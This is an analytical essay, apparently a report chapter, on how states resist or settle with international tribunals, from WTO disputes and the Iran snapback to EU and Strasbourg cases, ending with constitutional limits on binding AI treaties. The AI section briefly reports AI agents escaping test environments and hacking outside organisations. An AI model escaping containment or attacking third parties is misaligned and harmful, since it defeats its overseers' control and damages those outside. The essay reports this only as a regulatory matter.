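The arbitrators had refused Brazil an unconditional right to cross-retaliate, as the Office of the US Trade Representative emphasised at the time. Brazil first had to use up a yearly quota of retaliation against goods. Intellectual Property Watch's *WTO Ruling On Brazil-US Cotton Opens Door To Cross-Retaliation Against IP Rights* reported a Brazilian official as saying that this threshold might reach $460 million for 2009. In the end Brazil assigned $561 million to goods, which left $268.3 million for intellectual property and services.

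Washington was probably more worried about that smaller sum. A tariff on American goods also raises prices for Brazilians, whereas suspending a drug patent makes the medicine cheaper for them. Suspending intellectual property rights would also have hurt American drug and film companies, which had no stake in cotton but had considerable influence in Congress.

Brazil announced that it would begin retaliating on 6 April 2010. That month the two governments reached a preliminary deal, and in June a fuller one. The United States changed GSM-102 and agreed to pay $147.3 million a year to a new institute supporting Brazilian cotton growers until Congress revised its farm law. The annual payment was about 4 per cent of what the United States had been spending each year on its own cotton programmes. Several attempts in Congress to stop the payments failed. In October 2014, after Congress had replaced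 the main cotton subsidies with an insurance scheme, the United States paid a final $300 million. Brazil gave up its right to retaliate and promised not to challenge the new cotton programmes while that farm law lasted.

Brazil therefore won money and some reform after twelve years. It has a large economy and a drug industry able to copy patented medicines. USTR's *Subsidies on Upland Cotton* lists Benin and Chad among the third parties to the case. They depended far more on cotton than Brazil did but had no right to retaliate. Antigua and Barbuda, with fewer than 100,000 people, won a case against American restrictions on online gambling. In 2007 arbitrators allowed it to suspend $21 million a year of intellectual-property rights, but it has never done so, and the United States has kept the restrictions. By contrast, President George W. Bush lifted tariffs on steel in December 2003, within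 a month of losing an appeal, when the EU was about to impose duties on $2.2 billion of American exports.

### Appeals that nobody can hear

A state that loses a WTO case can now stop the procedure at the first step by appealing. The Appellate Body needs three members to hear an appeal and has not had three since December 2019, because the United States, which accuses the body of exceeding its powers, blocks new appointments. USTR's *Statements by the United States* (2023) gives an example. The anti-dumping agreement requires panels to accept any permissible interpretation that a national authority has adopted, yet the Appellate Body never found a permissible interpretation other than its own.

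WTO members cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending. Because the WTO's Appellate Body has no judges, the losing state can prevent a ruling from ever becoming binding by appealing it. The EU, China, Brazil and others have agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitration, but the United States has not joined them.

The United States used this method to stop four rulings on its metal tariffs. In 2018 President Donald Trump imposed duties of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, citing national security. On 9 December 2022 panels ruled for China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. The trade rules exempt any action that a state "considers necessary" for its essential security, but only in certain circumstances, such as a war or another emergency in international relations. The United States argues that the word "considers" lets each state judge for itself. The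 panels held that they could examine whether there was an emergency, and found none.

The day the reports came out, USTR (2022) announced that the United States would not hand decisions about its essential security to WTO panels and did not intend to remove the duties. The United States appealed on 27 January 2023. The Appellate Body once had three months to decide an appeal, according to Space War's *US appeals WTO verdicts on steel tariffs*, but *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports* states that this one puts the disputes on hold indefinitely. After returning to office, Trump raised both duties to 50 per cent for most countries in June 2025.

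The United States objected to any outside review of its security policy, which is a claim of sovereignty rather than of constitutional law. It did not argue that its constitution required the tariffs or prevented it from lifting them, and the president could have lifted them by proclamation. No constitutional amendment would therefore have resolved the dispute.

The American position has some merit. A government should not have to wait for a war before it protects an arms supplier, and a panel of three trade specialists is poorly placed to judge a security threat. USTR suggested that a state hurt by a security measure could claim compensation for lost trade without a panel judging the threat. But the tariffs were a poor case for deference. Johnson (2022) points out in *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings* that the Biden administration used them to extract import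 quotas from partners such as the EU.

China had put its own duties on American goods in 2018 without waiting for WTO authorization. In August 2023 another panel found those duties unlawful too, as CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* reports, and China also appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case. The United States and China thus both kept tariffs that panels had ruled unlawful. A smaller country can file the same kind of appeal, but its trading partners can hurt it more if they retaliate anyway.

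Published compliance rates are higher than these disputes suggest. WTO officials have often put compliance with its rulings at around 90 per cent. For ICJ judgments, Ferrer Lloret cites one estimate of 80 per cent for 1946 to 1987 and another of 60 per cent for 1987 to 2004. The two ICJ estimates come from different scholars judging small numbers of cases, so they do not prove a decline. The WTO figure excludes rulings that never became binding and can include states that complied only after years of delay. In January 2023 the United States was still filing regular progress reports on a case over Japanese steel that it had lost in 2001. The reports had reached their 235th addendum, and the administration was still promising to consult Congress.

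### The Iran snapback

The governments that negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried in advance to keep a veto from blocking the return of sanctions. The deal lifted UN sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. The United States wanted the sanctions back if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could have vetoed a new resolution to impose them.

Under Security Council Resolution 2231, any participant in the Iran nuclear deal could notify the Council of significant non-performance by Iran. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution, and Iran's friends could not use a veto to stop the sanctions from returning. Russia and China voted for this arrangement in 2015, and it was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

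The United States was the first to try to use the snapback mechanism, which restores UN sanctions on Iran. It did so in August 2020, two years after Trump had left the Iran nuclear deal, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named the United States as a participant. Thirteen of the other 14 Security Council members disagreed, and the UN did not restore the sanctions.

Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, notified the Council on 28 August 2025. By then Iran had accumulated about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, while the deal allowed enrichment only to 3.67 per cent. On 19 September only four of the 15 Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the decision by six months failed a week later, also with four votes. The sanctions formally returned for every UN member on 28 September.

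Iran, Russia and China call the snapback void. They argue that the Europeans skipped the dispute procedure and failed to deliver the economic benefits the deal promised. The Europeans reply that they invoked that procedure in January 2020 and that Iran's breaches were plain. Their case is stronger than the American one of 2020 because they were clearly still participants in the deal. The procedural objection is more serious, since years passed between the 2020 complaint and the snapback notification. No court has jurisdiction to settle the matter unless the Council or another UN body asks the ICJ for an opinion.

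The design worked as intended inside the Council, but sanctions also need customs officers and banks to apply them. The EU and Britain quickly reimposed their own sanctions. Russia, which took over the Council's presidency in October, said it did not regard the UN sanctions as in force, and China was buying most of Iran's exported oil. Iran abandoned an inspection arrangement it had made in September with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog. A mechanism can thus remove a great power's veto over a decision without making that power carry it out.

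### The Yukos award

Private creditors can sometimes enforce a ruling that governments will not. Separately from the Strasbourg case, Yukos's majority owners brought an arbitration against Russia under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy. In July 2014 a tribunal in The Hague found that Russia had expropriated their investment and awarded them just over $50 billion, the largest arbitration award ever made. The tribunal had already deducted 25 per cent because the company's tax schemes had contributed to its loss.

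Unusually, Russia's main defence invoked its constitution through a clause in the treaty itself. Russia had signed the treaty in 1994 but never ratified it. Signatories agreed to apply the treaty provisionally, to the extent that this was "not inconsistent with" their constitution, laws or regulations. Russia argued that its law did not let the government accept such arbitration without parliament's approval. A Dutch court agreed and annulled the award in 2016. The appeal court in The Hague restored it in 2020, reading the clause much more narrowly. That December Russia's Constitutional Court declared that the government could not have bound the country to arbitrate without ratification.

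The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the appeal court's reading in 2021, and on 17 October 2025 it rejected Russia's last appeal, which alleged fraud by the owners. By then, interest had raised the debt above $65 billion. English judges ruled in February 2025 that Russia could not reopen the question of whether it had agreed to arbitrate. In August 2025, however, an American appeals court told the trial court to decide that question for itself.

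The owners still had to find assets they could seize. More than 150 countries have joined a 1958 convention that obliges their courts to enforce foreign arbitral awards, and a state that agrees to arbitrate generally gives up its immunity from suit. It keeps its immunity from seizure, which Germany relied on in Rome. Creditors can still take commercial assets, but not embassies, warships or, in most countries, central bank reserves. Companies such as Gazprom and Rosneft are legally separate from the Russian state, so creditors cannot normally seize their property to cover the state's debts.

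The owners froze Russian assets in France and Belgium in 2015. Moscow threatened to retaliate against French and Belgian property in Russia, and both countries then passed laws that made it harder to seize a foreign state's assets. In the Netherlands the owners seized the trademarks of two Russian vodkas. When the Dutch litigation ended, eleven years after the award, the owners had not reported recovering any significant part of the debt.

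Those trying to enforce rulings against Russia cannot collect from the largest pool of Russian money in the West, the central bank reserves of about $300 billion that Western governments froze in 2022 in response to the invasion of Ukraine. Many lawyers defend the freeze as a countermeasure, which would mean that it has to be reversible. The EU has so far been readier to give Ukraine the income from the reserves than the reserves themselves. Belgium, which holds most of them, feared lawsuits and Russian retaliation. In December 2025 EU leaders decided to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine instead of lending it the Russian reserves.

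## Settlements and partial compliance

Some of the sharpest conflicts between national constitutions and international rulings ended without either side withdrawing its claim. The state changed its conduct, sometimes only slightly, and the international body accepted the change as sufficient.

### The German judgment on bond purchases

In March 2015 the European Central Bank (ECB) launched the Public Sector Purchase Programme, under which the euro area's central banks bought government bonds to raise inflation to the ECB's target of just under 2 per cent. By November 2019 the purchases had reached almost €2.1 trillion. Several groups of Germans complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the ECB was financing governments and making economic policy, which the treaties leave largely to the member states. The court referred the matter to the Court of Justice, which upheld the programme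 in *Weiss* on 11 December 2018.

On 5 May 2020 the German judges refused to follow that answer, by seven votes to one according to Freshfields' *The ECB's bond purchase programme in the crosshairs* (2020). The Federal Constitutional Court's press release *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020) gives their reasons. Under the principle of proportionality, the EU may not do more than its aims require. The judges thought this required the ECB to weigh its inflation target against the side effects of the purchases, such as losses for savers, cheaper borrowing for governments and the survival of companies that higher interest rates would have closed. They found no evidence that it had done so.

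The Court of Justice had asked only whether the ECB had made a manifest error, and had not considered these economic effects. The German court called that review "not comprehensible" and held that both the ECB and the Court of Justice had acted ultra vires under the test it set out in *Honeywell*. But it accepted, with misgivings, the finding in *Weiss* that the purchases were not disguised lending to governments.

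The remedy was much milder than the language. The German court has no authority over the ECB, so it addressed German institutions instead:

- The federal government and the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, had to press the ECB to assess whether the programme was proportionate.
- The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, had to stop taking part after three months and plan the sale of its bonds, unless the ECB adopted a new decision that gave convincing reasons why the programme was proportionate.

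The ECB could therefore satisfy the judgment by explaining its bond purchases, without reducing them. Nearly everyone preferred this because the alternative was a German withdrawal, which would have brought down the programme and endangered the euro, according to Euronews' *Brussels begins legal action against Germany over controversial ECB ruling* (2021).

### How documents met the order

The ECB's Governing Council discussed the costs and benefits of its purchases on 3 and 4 June 2020 and adopted two decisions that addressed proportionality. On 26 June the Bundesbank handed ECB documents, some of them classified, to the finance ministry, which forwarded them to the Bundestag. Members could read them in parliament's secret records office. On 2 July a broad majority of the Bundestag resolved that the ECB's assessment met the court's requirements, a month before the deadline.

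The route mattered because the ECB answers to the EU's courts, not national ones. It gave its papers to the Bundesbank, which belongs to the same system of central banks, and never had to defend itself before Germany's constitutional court.

Some of the complainants asked Germany's Federal Constitutional Court to enforce its judgment, but it dismissed their applications on 29 April 2021 (*Unsuccessful applications for an order of execution*, 2021). The applications were inadmissible because they attacked steps that the government and the Bundestag had taken after the judgment. They would have failed anyway, because those institutions have wide discretion in how they remedy a violation, and exceed it only if they do nothing or take plainly inadequate steps. The court declined to decide whether the ECB's assessment satisfied the principle of proportionality in every respect, although Euronews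 described the decision as the court's blessing for the assessment.

Bernd Lucke, one of the complainants, protested through the Alliance of Citizens' Will (2021) that the complainants had only wanted to see the assessment, and asked why the harmful effects of monetary policy had to stay secret. He had a point, because the court had faulted the ECB in 2020 for giving no reasons that a judge could check, yet a year later it accepted reasons that the public could not read in full and that the court itself had not checked.

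### The Commission closes the case

On 9 June 2021 the European Commission opened infringement proceedings against Germany. In its announcement, republished by IEU Monitoring, the Commission argued that the German court had deprived a Court of Justice judgment of its legal effect in Germany, and that the April order had not reversed this. DW's *EU launches infringement proceedings against Germany* reported that the Commission also called the German judgment a "serious precedent" for courts in other member states. *The PSPP Judgment of the German Federal Constitutional Court* (2021), a journal article, says that the Commission wanted to stop such decisions from spreading to states like Hungary and Poland. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal nonetheless issued its K 3/21 judgment four months later, while the German case was still open.

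Germany replied on 3 August, according to *(Follow-up) Infringement action concerning German Constitutional Court's PSPP judgment*, a request for the correspondence. The Commission closed the case on 2 December. In the European Commission's *December infringements package* (2021) it gave three reasons, all of them assurances from the German government:

- Germany recognises the primacy of EU law.
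- It accepts that Court of Justice decisions are final and binding, and that only that court can review the legality of EU acts, not German courts hearing constitutional complaints.
- It will use all the means at its disposal to avoid another ultra vires finding.

Giegerich (2021), in *All's well that ends well*, calls the reply a complete disavowal of the 2020 judgment. He also points out that the government has limited means of restraining the court. It cannot instruct the judges or overturn their decision. The assurance about constitutional complaints also describes a rule that the German court has never accepted. Germany therefore made a promise that its government could not fully guarantee.

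Giegerich still considers the outcome "the best possible damage limitation", and the Commission probably could not have obtained more. The Bundesbank had never stopped taking part in the programme, so Germany had no conduct to change. If the Commission had gone to the Court of Justice and won, the German government would have faced an order to undo a judgment of its own constitutional court, and that court would probably have had to respond.

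### The order of November 2026

The German court has since made a repeat less likely. In December 2022 it dismissed complaints against the EU's borrowing for the pandemic recovery fund. On 12 November 2026 it published an order rejecting two challenges to the Pandemic Emergency Purchase Programme, a second set of bond purchases, which the ECB began in 2020. The far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) had brought one, and a group of citizens and companies represented by the lawyer Markus Kerber had brought the other (Bentzien, 2026, *BVerfG verwirft Verfahren gegen PEPP-Programm der EZB*). The central banks still held €1,259 billion of securities from the programme.

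The court dismissed both because the challengers had not argued their case fully enough. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's (2026) summary of the order, anyone who alleges an ultra vires act must engage with the arguments of those involved in the dispute over powers. This includes the reasoned position of the government, the Bundestag and, where relevant, the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states. Their view is an important factor if they have examined the substance of the measure, including whether it exceeds the EU's powers.

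Complainants must now start by answering the German government's and parliament's reasons for not stopping an EU measure. This gives the 2021 assurances some practical force, because a complaint is less likely to succeed if the government has defended the measure with proper reasons. The standard is also slightly circular, since these complaints typically allege that the government and parliament failed to stop the EU. But the court kept its power of review. It did not rule that the pandemic programme was lawful, and a better-argued complaint about another measure could still succeed.

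### Taricco: the Court of Justice gives way

In the Italian dispute over limitation periods, the international court was the side that adjusted. The case, *Taricco*, began with a prosecution in Cuneo for evading VAT on champagne. Under Italy's criminal code, a procedural step such as an indictment could normally extend the time limit for a prosecution by only a quarter, and complex fraud cases often ran out of time before the final appeal. Because part of each country's VAT revenue funds the EU, the Court of Justice held on 8 September 2015 that Italian judges had to disregard these limits if they prevented effective punishment in a considerable number of serious fraud cases.

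Italy treats limitation periods as part of the criminal law itself, while many countries treat them as procedural rules, which a state may change while a case is pending. Under Article 25 of the Italian constitution, a defendant must therefore be able to know the limitation period when he acts. Italy's Constitutional Court explained this in Order 24 of January 2017, the reference in which it warned that it might refuse to apply *Taricco*. It added that no one could have foreseen that judgment and that "a considerable number" of cases was too vague a test for a judge to apply.

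The Court of Justice answered in *M.A.S. and M.B.* on 5 December 2017. The EU had not harmonised limitation periods for VAT offences at the relevant time, so Italy was free to treat them as part of its criminal law. Italian judges therefore did not have to disregard the limitation periods if doing so would make the law too vague or apply a harsher law retroactively. The Court based this exception on the EU's own Charter of Fundamental Rights and did not mention Italy's constitutional identity. This let it change the outcome without conceding that a national constitution can override EU law.

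In Judgment 115/2018, the Italian court went further than the concession it had been offered and held that the *Taricco* rule was too vague to apply in Italy at all, even to offences committed after 2015. The EU Court of Justice let the matter rest. The Italian parliament had already addressed part of the original problem in 2017 with an ordinary law that suspended the limitation period for part of the appeal process after a conviction. The exchange took less than three years, and some people accused of fraud escaped punishment as a result.

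### Prisoners' votes in Britain

John Hirst was serving a life sentence for manslaughter when he challenged a British statute that barred convicted prisoners from voting. On 6 October 2005 the Strasbourg Court ruled for him by 12 votes to 5. It objected that the ban applied automatically to about 48,000 people, whatever their crime or sentence, but it did not require Britain to let every prisoner vote.

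Britain has no codified constitution, but its politicians defended the ban on prisoners voting by citing parliamentary sovereignty, the principle that no other body can overrule an act of parliament. In November 2010 the Strasbourg Court, which had about 2,500 similar applications pending, gave the government six months to propose legislation. In February 2011 the House of Commons voted by 234 to 22 to keep the ban. The government published a draft bill in 2012 with three options, including no change. A parliamentary committee recommended giving the vote to prisoners serving a year or less, but the government never introduced a final bill.

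The Strasbourg court gradually asked for less. In a 2012 case against Italy, it accepted a ban on prisoners voting that depended on the length of the sentence, which showed that a modest reform would be enough. In 2014 and 2015 it found violations in the cases of more than 1,000 British prisoners but awarded them no compensation, so the government could lose repeatedly at almost no expense.

In November 2017 the justice secretary, David Lidington, announced two administrative changes. Prisoners on temporary release could vote, and courts would tell people they sent to prison that they were losing the right. He expected up to 100 offenders to benefit at any one time, out of a prison population of about 85,000 in England and Wales. The Committee of Ministers accepted the plan a month later and closed the case in December 2018, thirteen years after the judgment, although Parliament had not amended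 the statute. Scotland went further in 2020 and gave prisoners serving a year or less the vote in its own elections.

For prisoners held in jail in England, the voting ban is as automatic as it was in 2005, so it is hard to say that Britain has complied with *Hirst*. Its response is an extreme example of a common pattern. Andreas von Staden found in *Strategies of Compliance with the European Court of Human Rights* (2018) that Britain and Germany generally comply with judgments against them, but often choose measures that limit the domestic impact.

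### Two theories of compliance

In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue that states generally intend to keep their treaties, because they negotiated terms that suit them and because recalculating every obligation would take a lot of work. When states fall short, the usual causes are ambiguous wording, a lack of money or administrative capacity, and the time that large social changes take. Sanctions address none of these causes and are costly to organise, so Chayes and Chayes recommend monitoring, technical help and patient discussion of what the treaty requires. They add that a treaty can survive imperfect compliance as long as its members find the level of compliance acceptable.

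In their 1996 reply, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom suspected that compliance is high mainly because most treaties require little of states. They call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a state gains by cheating while the others comply, and the larger the punishment needed to deter it. Suppose a state gains 10 from breaking a shallow treaty and 100 from breaking a deep one. A penalty of 50 that is sure to be imposed will deter it from breaking the shallow treaty but not the deep one. If the other states impose the penalty only one time in ten, the expected penalty is 5, which is too small to protect either treaty.

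Each theory fits part of the European record. Many of the cases pending before the Committee of Ministers concern slow courts and overcrowded prisons, which look like problems of capacity and time. The Polish and Hungarian governments kept paying €1 million a day even though they were capable of complying and understood what the court required, so their conduct fits the theory of Downs and his colleagues better.

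*Hirst* fits neither theory well. Britain could easily have changed the law, and the ruling was clear after 2010. Nobody punished Britain either, yet it made a small concession. In both theories, the obligation is mostly fixed and the question is whether the state meets it, but in *Taricco* and *Hirst* the international body also reduced its demands. Chayes and Chayes allow for this with their idea of an acceptable level of compliance, but they say less about a state that can lower that level by holding out.

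### Domestic allies and changes of government

Neither theory covers domestic politics in much detail. Laurence Helfer and Erik Voeten studied it in *International Courts as Agents of Legal Change* (2014). They matched Strasbourg judgments on the rights of gay and transgender people with the laws of every Council of Europe member. To control for the general trend, they used similar policies on which the Court had not ruled. A judgment against one country substantially raised the chance that others would change their laws. Where the public was hostile to these rights, the effect was especially large if national courts could use the precedent to strike down a law, or if the party in power did not oppose equality.

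In *Are New Democracies Better Human Rights Compliers?* (2015), Sharanbir Grewal and Voeten compare similar Strasbourg judgments up to 2012. New democracies at first carried out judgments faster than established democracies, but were slower to carry out those that remained pending. They attribute this to new democracies wanting to prove themselves but sometimes lacking the courts and parliaments that can push a reluctant executive.

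Those institutions can also obstruct compliance. Alexandra Huneeus's *Courts Resisting Courts* (2011) examined compliance with orders of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which covers much of Latin America. States carried out 44 per cent of the orders that the executive could implement alone, and a far smaller share of those that also needed judges and prosecutors to act. Italy was similarly divided in 2014, when the government wanted to follow the ICJ's ruling and the Italian Constitutional Court did not.

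Evidence on changes of government is more indirect. Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel (2009) studied military alliances between 1919 and 1989. They found that when a new leader depended on different supporters from his predecessor, non-democratic states became more likely to break their alliances, but democratic states did not. These were commitments that the previous government wanted to keep, whereas Magyar and Tusk inherited rulings that their predecessors had resisted, and having different supporters made compliance easier.

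In all of these studies, courts chose how much to demand and governments decided which cases to settle early, so the figures cannot show what a given ruling would achieve against a different state. They do suggest that an international body should find out who inside the state wants to comply before deciding how much pressure to apply.

### Do settlements reward defiance?

Critics see the German settlement as a favour to a powerful state. Fabbrini, writing for the DCU Brexit Institute (2021), noted that the Commission took 13 months to act and then announced the case on page 14 or 15 of a 25-page list of infringements. He guessed that it did not want a fight with Germany. Verfassungsblog's *Taking the Law Seriously* (2021) mocked the proceedings as a show of treating large and small states alike that the governments in Budapest and Warsaw would laugh off. The closing of the case added to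 the appearance of favouritism. Germany only had to write a letter, whereas a case about the retirement of Polish Supreme Court judges, closed the same day, ended only after Poland had lost in the Court of Justice and repealed the rule.

Tanja Börzel and colleagues, in *Obstinate and Inefficient* (2010), analysed thousands of recorded violations of EU law and found that politically powerful member states broke the rules most, while small states with efficient administrations complied best. Daniel Kelemen and Tommaso Pavone, in *Where Have the Guardians Gone?* (2023), found that the European Commission opened 67 per cent fewer infringement cases in 2018 than in 2004 and sent 87 per cent fewer to the European Court of Justice. They attribute the fall largely to Commission leaders who wanted governments' support for new legislation and preferred quiet dialogue to lawsuits.

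But a state's size does not explain very well how the Commission treats defiance by constitutional courts. In 2012 the Czech Constitutional Court declared a Court of Justice judgment on pensions ultra vires, and in 2016 Denmark's Supreme Court refused to apply one on age discrimination. The Commission did not bring proceedings over either decision, so it was stricter with Germany than with these two much smaller states.

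The government's position explains more. Germany's government disowned its court's judgment, whereas Poland's prime minister had asked his country's court for its ruling. That difference justified the Commission's decision to open a case over the Polish judgments within weeks of closing the German one. Settlements are harder to defend in Britain's case, because the government itself refused to comply and still got most of what it wanted.

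Defenders of these settlements reply that confrontation would have done more harm. The euro survived the German judgment, and the Court of Justice kept the cooperation of the most influential constitutional court in Europe. Britain stayed in the Convention, although Theresa May, then home secretary, called in 2016 for it to leave. Securing the vote for a few thousand British prisoners was probably not worth the risk that more than 60 million people would lose access to the Strasbourg Court.

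That argument is strongest where the practical stakes are low and the dispute is mainly about authority, as in the German case. It also depends on how the state behaved before the settlement. Italy's judges asked the Court of Justice a question and waited for the answer, so the Court could give way without encouraging others to disobey. Britain refused to comply for thirteen years, until the Committee of Ministers accepted a concession to about 100 people. Other governments could see that Britain had held out without being fined and had conceded little. The Commission will face the same problem if Hungary offers it a nominal change to its asylum rules.

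## Constitutional objections to binding AI commitments

Poland, Hungary and Britain resisted rulings under treaties they had ratified. Governments have promised one another far less about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the training runs that produce them. In a training run, a developer builds a model by processing huge amounts of data on thousands of chips, often for months. No state has yet had to tell an international body that its constitution forbids it to stop a training run. But many of the arguments an American, Chinese or European government would make are predictable, because courts have already heard similar ones in cases about murder, migratory birds, pesticides and surveillance.

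### What exists now, and whom it binds

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first treaty on AI in general, but it is not yet in force. The Dutch government's treaty register entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Overheid.nl), listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The EU is not a member, so four more signatories must ratify, at least three of them members.

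Even in force, the Council of Europe's AI convention would barely affect a training run. Under Article 3, a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. It does not cover national defence or most research on systems not yet available for use. The convention creates no court, so parties report to a conference of the parties and settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. They also choose how to deal with private companies, and the EU declared when it ratified that it would do so through its AI Act.

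The AI Act is much stricter, but it regulates companies that offer AI in the EU, not foreign states. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August. In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, two American developers, about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies within weeks.

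*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. The Act exempts research, so the Commission may have to argue that the companies failed to assess risks during it. A developer can also train a model without offering it in Europe, which leaves the Commission with nothing to take off the market.

President Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's term for AI, on 29 September 2026. The accord places the United States under no obligation to any other state. It is also voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The companies promise technical controls, an internal oversight team, an outside auditor and a board committee, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor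 or testing method. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree which ones to pass on (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). After Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve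 humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The commitments announced so far are political, and no outside body can rule on a breach of them.

No international body can yet order a state to stop an AI training run. The UN Security Council comes closest, because it can bind every UN member when it finds a threat to peace. In 2006, it ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment. But the United States and China, where the leading AI developers are based, could each veto an order to stop a training run.

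Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the EU renewed its push for a global pact after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. He also describes an open letter asking EU leaders to back Canada's proposed international Technology Stability Board.

### Reid, Holland and the limits of the treaty power

In 1953 Clarice Covert killed her husband, an American air force sergeant, at a base in England, and an American military court tried her without a jury under an agreement with Britain. The Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that the military could not try her. Justice Hugo Black wrote that "no agreement with a foreign nation can confer power" on any branch of government free from the Constitution's restraints. Only three colleagues joined his opinion, and two others agreed with the result on narrower grounds. But a majority adopted his principle in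 *Boos v. Barry* (1988), when the Court struck down a ban on hostile signs near embassies in Washington. The government had defended the ban as a way to meet its treaty duty to protect diplomats.

An American court would refuse to enforce an AI commitment that violated the Bill of Rights, and Congress could not change that with a statute. The United States would still be in breach of its obligations to the other parties.

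The Senate has tried to avoid conflicts between treaties and the Constitution. When the United States joined the Genocide Convention in 1988, it attached a reservation that the treaty requires nothing the Constitution prohibits, "as interpreted by the United States". Several European governments objected that a party may not use its own law to excuse breaking a treaty. They had a good point, because nobody could tell from the reservation which duties the United States had accepted. The United States attached a more precise reservation to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, rejecting the article that requires states to ban war propaganda and incitement to hatred to the extent that it would restrict free speech.

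*Reid* protects individual rights, but because of *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) it does not help an American state that wants to keep a subject out of federal control. Federal judges had struck down a 1913 statute on migratory birds, ruling that Congress had no power over the states' wildlife. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, and Congress passed a new statute to carry it out. When Missouri sued, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes held that a valid treaty lets Congress pass the laws needed to implement it, even on a subject it could not otherwise regulate. He noted that the treaty violated no express prohibition in the Constitution, which is why *Holland* and *Reid* are compatible.

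*Holland* is still law, but in *Bond v. United States* (2014) three justices would have limited the power to make or implement treaties. Prosecutors had used the statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention against a Pennsylvania woman who smeared chemicals on the door handle and letterbox of her husband's lover. The majority avoided the constitutional question by holding that the statute did not cover such a local crime.

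A government that wanted to resist an AI treaty could hope for a majority to side with those three, but it would gain little. Congress can already regulate interstate commerce without a treaty, and chips, computing services and AI models are traded across state lines.

### Rules that change after ratification

A treaty might forbid training runs above a fixed amount of computing power. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount, so a committee of the parties would have to lower the limit regularly, which American law makes difficult.

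The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, banned most use of the pesticide methyl bromide in rich countries from 2005 but allowed exemptions for critical uses. In later decisions, the parties set each country's exempt quantities and asked governments to account for existing stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the US Environmental Protection Agency for violating those decisions. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court in Washington held that courts could not enforce them as law. The Senate had approved the protocol and Congress had written it into a statute, but neither had approved the later decisions. Treating them as law would have raised the question of whether Congress may give its lawmaking power to an international body. The court therefore read them as political commitments, which governments enforce by negotiating.

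If the same reasoning applied to AI, an American developer could ignore each new limit until Congress or a federal agency adopted it.

The judgment is narrower than it appears, because the court interpreted one statute in a way that avoided the constitutional question. It did not hold that Congress can never tell an agency to follow an international body. Federal drug law has required something similar since 1970. When a UN drugs treaty requires control of a new substance, the attorney general must control it, though he chooses the category. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court also upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company calculates the figures but a federal agency makes the final decision.

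An implementing statute would probably survive a constitutional challenge if the international committee set the limit and an American agency had to issue a matching regulation by a deadline. Companies could still challenge each regulation in court. If the agency had real power to refuse to issue a regulation, it could also put the United States in breach of its commitment. Congress would therefore have to give the agency enough discretion to satisfy American judges, but not enough to let the limit lapse.

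### Inspecting a private data centre

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an Idaho plumbing and electrical contractor turned away a workplace safety inspector who had no warrant, and the Supreme Court agreed with him. But the Court made such warrants easy to get, since an inspector need not suspect a violation if a neutral plan selected the site.

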